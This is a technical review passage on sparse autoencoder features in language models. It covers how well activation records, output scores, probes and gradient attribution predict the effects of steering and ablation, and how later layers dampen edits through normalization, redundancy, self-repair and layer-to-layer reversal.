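The rank weight barely changes the output score. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank lower than 100th, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the weight for such a token is at least 0.9996. The score is therefore close to the probability of one token after a very large push, which favors features that promote a single word. A feature that gave 20 sailing words a probability of 5% each would score only 0.05, even though the next word would be certain to concern sailing.

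### Input features early, output features late

Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B (2,600 features) and Gemma-2-9B (4,200 features), using Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 features each. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores also rose in later layers.

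Two examples from Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference, both steered after the prompt "She saw a":

| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens in $\ell$ | Variants of "primary" | Variants of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | A sentence about a teacher | A fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |
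| Strong steering | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

The input score of zero means the "hair" feature never fired most strongly on one of its own top 20 tokens in the sampled sentences. Someone searching for features that fire on the word "hair" could miss it, even though it is good for making the model write about hair.

For the "primary" feature, the paper describes moderate steering as having no effect, but reports that strong steering makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary". So the direction does influence the text, by making the words that usually follow "primary" more likely. The sentence about a teacher may be a weaker version of the same effect, though one example can't establish that. The output score is near zero, presumably because it measures the effect on "primary" and not on "school".

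This matters for interpreting the change with depth. An early feature's top tokens may match the word the model has just read, while later layers turn that information into predictions of other words. In that case, a low output score shows that the feature doesn't promote the tokens in $\ell$, but the feature may still have a large effect on the output. The defense given for using the projection in early layers is that many features there have coherent top tokens. This is good evidence that the projection can identify what an early feature represents, but not what the feature will cause the model to write.

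A few features, called hybrid features, score highly on both measures. One at layer 18 has "contact" as its top token, an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, but steering with it makes the model repeat "lenses". Steering with another, for "mission", makes the model write "statement". Both features get their output scores because the generated word also appears in the token list $\ell$, below the top token.

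To check this pattern, the authors measured the pointwise mutual information between each generated token $a$ and the feature's top token $b$,

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \ln \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero when two words occur together as often as chance would predict and positive when they occur together more often. Features with high input scores produced words with higher values, including those with high output scores. For features with only a high output score, the average was negative, probably because they repeat their top token and few words directly follow themselves. The comparison used only 100 to 200 token pairs per model. It suggests that many hybrid features work like the "primary" feature, by making the model act as if it had just read a word, and the authors think they may be less suitable for steering.

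### Does the output score predict steering?

Arad and colleagues first tested this with 50 prompts and continuations of up to 20 tokens. They counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in each continuation, choosing a steering strength for each feature that balanced this count against fluency. The average count was 0.5–0.6 across all features. Keeping only the features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to 1.1–1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

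Part of this gain comes from layer depth. Simply keeping features from the later layers raised the average to about 0.8, though the output score still helped within those layers. The test is also partly circular, because the same 20 tokens determine both the output score and the measure of success.

The *AxBench* benchmark is a more independent test because its judge looks for a named concept without seeing $\ell$. It uses 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. It selects the steering strength for each pair using five instructions and tests it on five others. The maximum score is 2. ReFT-r1 and LoReFT, included for comparison, learn a change to the model's activity from examples of the concept.

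| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, originally published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, originally published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
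| LoReFT, originally published | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting, originally published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's main claim is that filtering features by output score improves SAE steering two- to threefold. The gain over the published SAE scores is 2.9-fold at layer 20 and 3.4-fold at layer 31, but the gain over the paper's own unfiltered run is only 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. At layer 31, three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 was already present in the unfiltered run.

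The paper suggests that the unfiltered scores rose either because its run used different instructions or because scores from a judge model are unstable. Either would be a problem for the comparison with other methods, whose scores come from the original benchmark. Filtered SAEs appear to beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, but if a new run can raise the SAE score by 0.247 without any filtering, it might also raise the ReFT-r1 score. The paper also claims that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's performance at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, a different fine-tuning method, which scored 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, it would be 86.7%.

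A more basic problem is that the filter removes a concept from the average when its feature scores too low. It doesn't look for a better feature for that concept, so steering doesn't improve for any concept that remains. The paper doesn't report how many pairs survive, but the averages set a limit. If a share $q$ of the layer-20 pairs survives with an average of 0.546, and no pair can score below zero, then

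$$0.546\,q \le 0.293, \qquad \text{so } q \le 0.54.$$

The strictest filter must therefore have removed at least 46% of the layer-20 concepts, and more if those it removed scored above zero. The same calculation for layer 31 gives at least 17%. Counting the removed concepts as failures would bring the filtered average at layer 20 down to 0.293 or lower. Someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept can use the filter to see that a feature probably won't work, but not to find a replacement.

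The output score is still meaningful as a prediction, since a score computed from one neutral prompt identifies features that steer better according to a separate judge. At layer 20, however, a stricter cut-off lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.338, which suggests that the prediction is fairly noisy. The output score also can't detect a misleading label. If the label for the "hair" feature described the words it fires on, the feature would pass the filter, but a judge looking for the labeled concept would give it a low score. Later selection methods still test a feature's effects. Khan and colleagues also discard features that barely change the output, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that ranking features by activation statistics alone is suboptimal.

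### Features that fire on a single word

Some features fire on one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, for instance, a layer-0 feature for "Manhattan" fires on about 0.011% of tokens. These features are easy to label. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of ablating them in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (preprint, July 2026).

Researchers selected features whose decoder directions closely resembled the embedding of one token, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. They zero-ablated each feature wherever it fired in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own token. For comparison, they ablated other features with similar activation strengths and measured the same logit. Across seven combinations of model and SAE collection, ablating the single-token features lowered the logit significantly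 more than ablating the comparison features in 178 of 208 layers.

| Model and SAEs | Significant layers | Median change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 |
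| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 |

Most of these effects are tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by about 0.24%, while the Llama-3.1-8B figure corresponds to a drop of about 31%. The averages are larger than the medians in many layers, so a minority of features probably account for much of the effect.

The choice of logit also limits the test. The "Manhattan" feature fires when the model has just read "Manhattan", so the test measures how much the feature raises the chance of writing "Manhattan" again immediately, which is rarely the right continuation. The feature might matter much more for predicting what comes after "Manhattan", just as the "primary" feature promoted "school". Measuring the KL divergence over all tokens would capture this effect.

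Cho and colleagues picked features that point toward the chosen token, so ablating them was also likely to have some effect on its logit. They tried to control for this by ablating other features that point toward the token, but close matches were scarce. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the nearest available features lowered the logit by 1.318 on average, compared with 1.908 for the single-token features. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a small set of well-matched controls had almost no effect, which is better evidence that single-token features are distinctive.

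In the Gemma models, the effect grew with depth. With Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average change went from −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to −0.262 in the last. This resembles the shift in output scores that Arad and colleagues found in the same family of models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was largest at layer 1, at −1.828, and shrank to −0.108 by layer 30. The shift toward output features with depth may be less general than the Gemma results suggest.

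Cho and colleagues also report that ablations in early layers disrupt the layers after them 4 to 16 times as much in total as ablations in late layers do. However, in a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has on average seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over those layers, this could explain much of the difference.

The study also compared SAE collections by reading the token's rank from the residual stream at the edited layer. After ablation, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of Llama Scope features, compared with 62–71% for four of the five Gemma combinations and 91% for the other. The study interprets the high figures as redundancy, with other features compensating for the one removed. But none of its Llama Scope SAEs were trained on a Gemma model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of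 the SAE collection from that of the model. Redundancy also fits poorly with the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose features had by far the largest median effect on the final logit.

Comparisons within one model are more convincing. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with the Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK SAE. At layer 1, the average effect in TopK SAEs rose from 0.036 to 0.152 as the number of features allowed per token fell from 100 to 25, perhaps because fewer features shared the information about each word. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend. The effect of removing a feature that fires on a given word can therefore vary greatly between SAEs, even in the same layer of the same model.

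## Why activation records do not settle what an edit will do

Suppose a complete record shows when a feature fired on a set of prompts and how probable the model made the right answer each time. Even if the answer was more probable whenever the feature fired strongly, the record can't establish that raising the feature by hand will make the answer more probable still. This is true even when the feature's encoder and decoder directions are identical. The record only covers combinations of activity that ordinary text produces, and an edit to one feature may create a combination that none of the prompts did. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this claim and measure how much it matters in four models.

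### Two coordinates that always move together

One of their examples has only two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal on every prompt. They could be the strengths of a feature for sails and a feature for boats that always fire together. The readout $F$ is $x_2$, so changing $x_1$ alone has no effect on it. Across prompts, though, the readout rises by 1 whenever $x_1$ does. From this correlation, we would expect adding 1 to $x_1$ to raise the readout by 1, but the readout stays the same because the edit doesn't change $x_2$.

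More prompts won't help as long as the coordinates stay equal. Consider a family of models, one for each value of $t$:

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

$x_1 - x_2$ is zero on every prompt, so all these models give the same outputs. But adding 1 to $x_1$ changes the readout by $t$, which could be 0, 1 or −5. All of the models would produce the same record, so no correlation, firing count or difference in averages can distinguish between them.

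The general result concerns the attribution of an edit, the gradient estimate of its effect, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ stands for the activity at every token position after the first. Let $V$ contain every direction that one can build from differences between the recorded prompts. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any recorded prompt $x_0$, and define $F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_0)$. This function agrees with $F$ on the whole record, but its attribution is

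$$\alpha_\zeta(\Delta) = \alpha(\Delta) + \bar{u}\cdot\zeta,$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar{u}$ lies outside $V$, some choice of $\zeta$ gives any attribution one likes, so the record doesn't even determine whether the edit raises or lowers the readout.

In the experiments, about 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$. This figure is high partly because $V$ was small. Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts and $V$ had at most ten dimensions. The residual stream in these models has between 768 and 4,096 entries at each position. With enough varied prompts, $V$ could grow to include most edits, and the result would no longer apply to them.

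The result also allows for functions $F_\zeta$ that no trained network would plausibly compute. Anyone with the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient directly.

### Three errors in a probe's prediction

A correlation doesn't determine how large the effect of an edit should be. To predict this size, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe, which regresses the readout on the scalar projection of the last token's residual stream onto the feature's decoder direction. They multiply the slope, called the probe coefficient, by the average change that an edit makes to this projection to get the predicted effect, $\rho$.

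Let $b$ be the slope of a regression of the readout on all the activity, and $\gamma$ the average gradient. Let $v$ be the change in activity that, across prompts, usually accompanies the change the edit makes to the probe's input. Then

$$\rho = v\cdot b, \qquad \alpha = \bar{u}\cdot\gamma + e, \qquad e = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta - \bar{u})\cdot(\nabla F - \gamma)\big],$$

and subtracting one from the other splits the probe's error into three parts:

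$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{v\cdot(b - \gamma)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar{u})\cdot\gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{e}_{\text{covariance}}$$

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column below adds the average effect of actually making the edit.

| Source of error | Activity across prompts | Readout | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual effect |
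|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $x_1 = x_2$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the curvature example, the straight line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the cubic has slope 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable error arises because the pattern $v$ includes everything that tends to change with the feature, while the edit changes only the feature. Feature splitting could cause this error by spreading a concept over several features that fire together. A difference in token positions could also cause it. For example, if a feature fires only in the middle of a prompt, a probe on the last token predicts that ablating the feature will do nothing, even if the feature affects the answer.

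The covariance error is the term described earlier that affects ablation but not steering by addition. In the example, ablation changes only the prompts where $x$ is 2, which are also where the readout is sensitive to $x$. The probe does not account for this overlap, so its prediction is half the attribution.

But the probe predicts the effect of full ablation exactly, while the attribution is twice the actual effect. Ablation moves $x$ from 2 to 0, and the record includes prompts where $x$ is 0. So when an edit produces a state that also occurs on text, a record can predict the effect better than a gradient can. Ablating one sparse feature probably comes closer to producing such a state than clamping the feature at several times its maximum, although the other activations will still reflect text on which the feature fired.

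### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues used one SAE at one layer in each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms, finding the last letter of a word and adding numbers. The readout was the log-probability of the right answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. Their main selection method, FDFI, ranks features by how much their activations help predict the readout, and accounts for correlations between features.

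| Model | Feature–task pairs | Median attribution, % of probe coefficient | Same figure if only noise separated them | Correct sign for ablations: attribution | Correct sign for ablations: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 22.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 8.0% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 6.7% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 17.0% | 97% | 35% |

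The probe overstates the effect of steering, but probably by less than the measured factor of 20 or more, much of which could be noise. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true coefficient equaled the attribution and only sampling error separated the estimate from it. The median attribution was still just 6.7% of the estimated coefficient in Gemma-2-9B, because estimates from so few prompts are often far too large. The observed medians were lower than in any of the 20,000 simulations, so noise does not explain the whole gap. Tests on individual pairs found a significant gap for 227 of 756, and the coefficient was larger in 225 of those.

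The close match between attribution and the effects of small steering steps is mainly a check on the calculation, since these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

On ablation, a harder test, the attribution for a given prompt had the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe did worse than chance because it predicted zero whenever the feature was inactive on the last token, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided nearly all of these zeros, but they still had the wrong sign for 16–54% of pairs and predicted effects that were too large. The attribution predicted the size of effects less accurately than their sign. Its correlation with the measured effects was above 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

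The "Turkish" prompt mentioned earlier comes from this study. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating its top-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The top-ranked feature also had the larger edit (length 97, compared with 24), so ranking by edit size would have failed to identify the more influential feature here too. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, fairly close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201.

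This example is biased in favor of attribution because it had to come from a task on which attribution had beaten FDFI. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the answer's probability by only 0.014 and 0.007, respectively. None of these ablations changed the model's most probable answer.

### Larger edits and sets of features

Attribution is a local estimate, so it quickly loses accuracy as edits grow. When Guo and colleagues added a feature at a strength equal to its maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half for 4–24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times the maximum, this rose to 65–74%. The estimate was somewhat more accurate for features selected for their large probe coefficients, where it was off by more than half for 39–60% of pairs at the larger strength.

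The advantage in choosing features shrinks in the same way. In 28 combinations of model and task, the authors checked how often each ranking put the feature with the largest steering response (per unit of edit) first:

| Ranking | One standard deviation | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
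| Random choice (expected) | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At five times the maximum activation, attribution was barely better than guessing, so anyone planning to steer that strongly would have to test the features at that strength.

Summed attributions can also wrongly predict the effect of ablating a set of features. On the prompt about Italy, they predicted that ablating either of two different sets of ten features would make the right answer more probable, but both ablations made it less probable.

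Attribution was still useful for choosing sets of up to ten features to ablate. On held-out prompts, its sets had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. Its sets also had larger effects than FDFI's in 23 of the 28, but FDFI's sets had the larger average effect on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference between the two methods was not statistically clear. FDFI uses only records of activity and output, so such records can help find influential features, even though they can't establish what a particular edit will do.

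These results all concern the log-probability of a single known answer at one layer of each model, not generated text. The Llama-3.1-8B results come from only 23 pairs.

### What a probe finds and what the model uses

To change how a model handles a concept such as truthfulness, researchers often train a probe to detect the concept and then steer along the probe's direction. But the best direction for detection may be a poor one for steering. Suppose two coordinates share the same background noise $n$, and the concept adds 1 to the first, so that $x_1 = n + 1$ when the concept is present and $x_1 = n$ when it is absent, while $x_2 = n$ in both cases. The best detector is $x_1 - x_2$, because the subtraction cancels the noise. Steering along that direction would raise $x_1$, as the concept does, but would also lower $x_2$, which the concept does not affect.

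Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a detector of this kind and the plain difference in average activity with and without the concept. They used three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared directions at the same KL divergence on unrelated text, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best detector was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

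*Decodability is Not Causality* ranked SAE features in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a probe for true statements, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The prompts told the model to answer deceptively. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

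| Ablated features | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings (16 features) | 13.0% |
| High in both rankings (54 features) | 26.9% |
| High in the probe ranking only | 6.1% |
| Random | 1.0% |

The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller on held-out statements (12.2% versus 8.5%). The flips also didn't make the model more truthful. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

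Neither ranking reflects whether a feature fires on these prompts. When the study combined alignment with activation strength, ablating the top 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 13.0% for the 16 shared features, even though this selection didn't use the model's gradient. For ablation, activation records therefore seem to add a lot to a probe, because they identify which features have activation to remove.

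A probe's confidence about an individual case may not predict how steering will affect that case. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between the two.

A direction can also steer a model when the answer can't be read from the model's intermediate activity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as reversing a word. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector produced correct answers even though projecting the intermediate activity onto the vocabulary didn't reveal them. In 3 others, the answer was readable but steering failed. Both of these studies concern whole directions, so they are only indirect evidence about SAE features.

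### Separate concepts with overlapping effects

Steering with a feature can have wide effects even when the feature tracks a single concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By standard correlational measures, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most features were informative about only one concept, although predicting a concept well usually took ten or more features.

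For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", they then chose the feature with the highest attribution and clamped it to five times its maximum. Probes on the model's last layer estimated how the probability of every value changed. For a target value $z_i$, the selectivity of the feature is

$$S = \frac{|\Delta \ln p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta \ln p(z_j)|},$$

where the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. A perfectly selective feature would have a denominator of zero. In most settings, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33. At 0.25, the changes in unrelated values add up to four times the change in the target. There are seven to nine such values, depending on the target, so each one changes about half as much as the target on average.

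The best features had a selectivity above 1 in some of the Gemma-2-2B SAEs. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects must have come from each feature on its own rather than from interactions between them. Choosing features by correlation can't explain the side effects either, because Mueller and colleagues used attribution to pick them. However, they clamped the features at a strength where Guo and colleagues found attribution to be unreliable.

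Some of the side effects that make these features look unselective may be probe errors rather than changes in what the model would write. The last-layer probes were trained on unedited activations, and clamping a feature to five times its maximum moves the activations well outside that range. Comparing text generated with and without steering would help settle this.

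## How later layers weaken or cancel an edit

Researchers often have to clamp a feature to several times its maximum activation before the model's text changes. Part of the reason lies in the layers after the edit, which can shrink it, ignore it, reverse it or respond to it differently on each prompt. Even when the edit does reach the text, the model may write its way back to the original topic. The evidence for these mechanisms comes from experiments on different parts of the model:

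| Mechanism | What the experimenters edited |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Attention heads and neurons |
| Directions that barely reach the vocabulary | Neurons and some dense SAE features |
| Redundancy | SAE features, mainly in toy models |
| Self-repair | Attention heads and attention layers |
| Reversal by the next layer | Outputs of whole layers |
| Flat regions | Whole activations and several kinds of direction, including SAE features |
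| Recovery during generation | SAE features |
| Effects that vary with context | SAE features |

Attention heads are units that work side by side in an attention layer. The neurons belong to MLP layers, which process each token separately.

### Normalization

Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and the model rescales the final vector again before the unembedding. The usual methods, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, divide the vector by a number proportional to its length. Later layers therefore respond mainly to the vector's direction, so an edit that changes only its length has little effect on them.

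For a residual vector of length $R$ and an edit of size $s$ at right angles to it, the angle $\theta$ of the turn is given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{s}{R},$$

and the rescaling multiplies the original content by $\cos\theta$. With $R = 100$:

| Edit size | Turn | Original content left after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9° | 99.9% |
| 50 | 26.6° | 89% |
| 500 | 78.7° | 20% |

Ablating the hypothetical sailing feature at a typical firing is an edit of size 4, which turns this vector by about 2 degrees. That can still change the output if later layers are sensitive to the edit's direction. An edit that points along the residual vector doesn't turn it, so the next layer receives the same input. An edit's effect also shrinks if later layers lengthen the residual vector. If its length grows to 300 and no layer amplifies the edit, the turn from an edit of size 50 falls from 27 to 9 degrees.

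Rescaling can also hide the effect of removing something. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for attention heads. A head's direct effect, $DE$, is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token through the unembedding alone. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final rescaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

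$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head would leave 14.5 if the normalization scale stayed fixed. If the removal also shortens the final vector by 2%, normalization multiplies the remaining 14.5 by about 1.02, giving 14.79. The logit falls by only 0.21, less than half the expected 0.5, even though no layer has compensated for the removal.

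This offset averaged roughly 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere describe it as a share of total self-repair, which is a different quantity. The type of ablation also matters. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, zero-ablating the head always shortened the final vector, while substituting the head's output on unrelated text shortened it 91% of the time.

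This repair has less effect on probabilities, because the rescaling raises competing logits too. If a competing token has a logit of 13 and the head doesn't affect it directly, the gap between the two tokens starts at 2.0. After the ablation it is $1.02 \times (14.5 - 13) = 1.53$, compared with 1.5 without rescaling. The rescaling restores only 0.03 of the 0.5 lost from the logit difference, even though it restores most of the loss in the single logit. Researchers who measure a logit difference or KL divergence should therefore see much less of this effect.

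### Directions that barely reach the vocabulary

The unembedding matrix maps some directions in the residual stream to almost zero. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on any logit. A large edit along them can leave every logit nearly unchanged, apart from the effect of rescaling by the final layer norm.

Some neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied them in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons have unusually large output weights even though training penalizes large weights, which suggests that they are useful to the model. To find out how, the researchers fixed a neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with the final rescaling free to adjust and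 once with it frozen. In GPT-2 small, freezing the rescaling removed a substantial part of the effect for six of these neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

These neurons lengthen the final vector, so the rescaling shrinks all the logits. If two tokens' logits differ by 2.0 and the rescaling shrinks them by 10%, the gap falls to 1.8 and the less likely token's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.14. The tokens keep the same order, so greedy decoding produces the same text. Sampling would produce slightly more varied text, but the changes would share no topic.

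Ablating some of Sun and colleagues' nullspace features changed the model's confidence, which is the closest evidence for SAE features. In earlier layers, a direction that the unembedding ignores may still have a large effect, because later layers can read it and write the result to a direction that the unembedding does read.

### Redundancy between features

Near-duplicate features weaken ablation but hardly affect steering. Suppose three sailing features each have an activation of 4 on the same token, and their decoder directions have length 1 and a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.9. Together they contribute a vector of length 11.6. Ablating one leaves a vector of length 7.8, or about two-thirds of the sailing content. But steering with any one of them pushes the residual stream in nearly the same direction as steering with all three (cosine similarity 0.97).

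The obvious test for redundancy is to ablate the three features together, but KL divergence can make redundancy look stronger than it is. If KL divergence grows with the square of the edit size, removing one feature has only about an eighth of the effect of removing all three. The three separate effects then add up to little more than a third of the joint effect, even if nothing in the model compensates for a missing feature. A logit difference is easier to interpret here because it changes roughly in proportion to a small edit.

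An ablation can also fail because the feature was not active in the first place. In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire because a more specific one carries its content. Bal (2026), in the single-author preprint *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, describes another cause in a toy model that represents 32 concepts in 8 dimensions. Two concepts can point in opposite directions along the same line, and an SAE feature on that line may match both if the sign is ignored but fire for only one. In five such pairs, ablating the feature had no effect on the other concept, but steering with it still controlled that concept. Of the 22 concepts with a closely matching feature, 17 never activated that feature in a poorly trained SAE, and 2 never did in a well-trained one.

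Bal's test of a published GPT-2 small SAE found one such case among seven matched features, too few to estimate a rate. Still, it is worth checking whether the feature fired and how large the edit was before attributing a weak result to later layers.

### Self-repair after ablation

In self-repair, later components change their output in response to an ablation, whereas redundant content is already present beforehand. The main studies date from 2023 and 2024 and concern attention rather than SAE features.

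In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 7 billion parameters prompts about facts, such as which sport a named person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it, even though later layers also lost information that they might have used. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the token's logit, and MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the replaced output. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random components during training, so training had not prepared it for missing parts.

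Rushing and Nanda found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads on general text, across several model families. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE.$$

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

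Some self-repair comes from neurons that routinely cancel part of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, but the head's net contribution was 0.3. Ablation measures this correctly, while the direct effect overstates it. In over 40% of the cases examined for one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

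It is unclear how far these results carry over to SAE features. Replacing a whole attention layer is usually a much larger edit than removing one feature, and might trigger a stronger response. Showing that self-repair explains the weak ablation effects that Munigety and Cho and colleagues found would require recording the later components before and after the ablation and checking that they changed in the compensating direction.

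### Reversal by the next layer

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) suggests that cancellation is a normal part of how many models work. It compares what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average cosine similarity between these contributions was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. It would be zero or positive if each layer only added new content. At −0.2, the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one added, if both contributions have the same length. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

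To test whether the second layer was reacting to the first, researchers multiplied the first layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the factor. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer's output partly replaced it in some cases, as in the self-repair experiments.

They also estimated which directions a layer reverses. For a small edit $\Delta$ to a layer's input, the residual stream after that layer changes by about

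$$\Delta + J\Delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the layer's output responds to its input. For certain directions, $J\Delta$ has a component $\lambda\Delta$ along the edit, so a share $1 + \lambda$ of the edit survives along its own direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, for pairs of layers that showed reversal, the values of $\lambda$ for the strongest directions in the previous layer's output clustered around −1 and 0.5. With $\lambda = -1$, nothing remains of an edit of size 10. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it grows to 15. For pairs without reversal, most values were near 0, which leaves the edit unchanged.

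An edit may still have an effect when the value is −1. $J\Delta$ can also have a component perpendicular to the edit, so the layer might erase one direction while writing the same information along another. The analysis covers only the component along the original direction, and the 50 directions examined in each case accounted for only a little over 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output.

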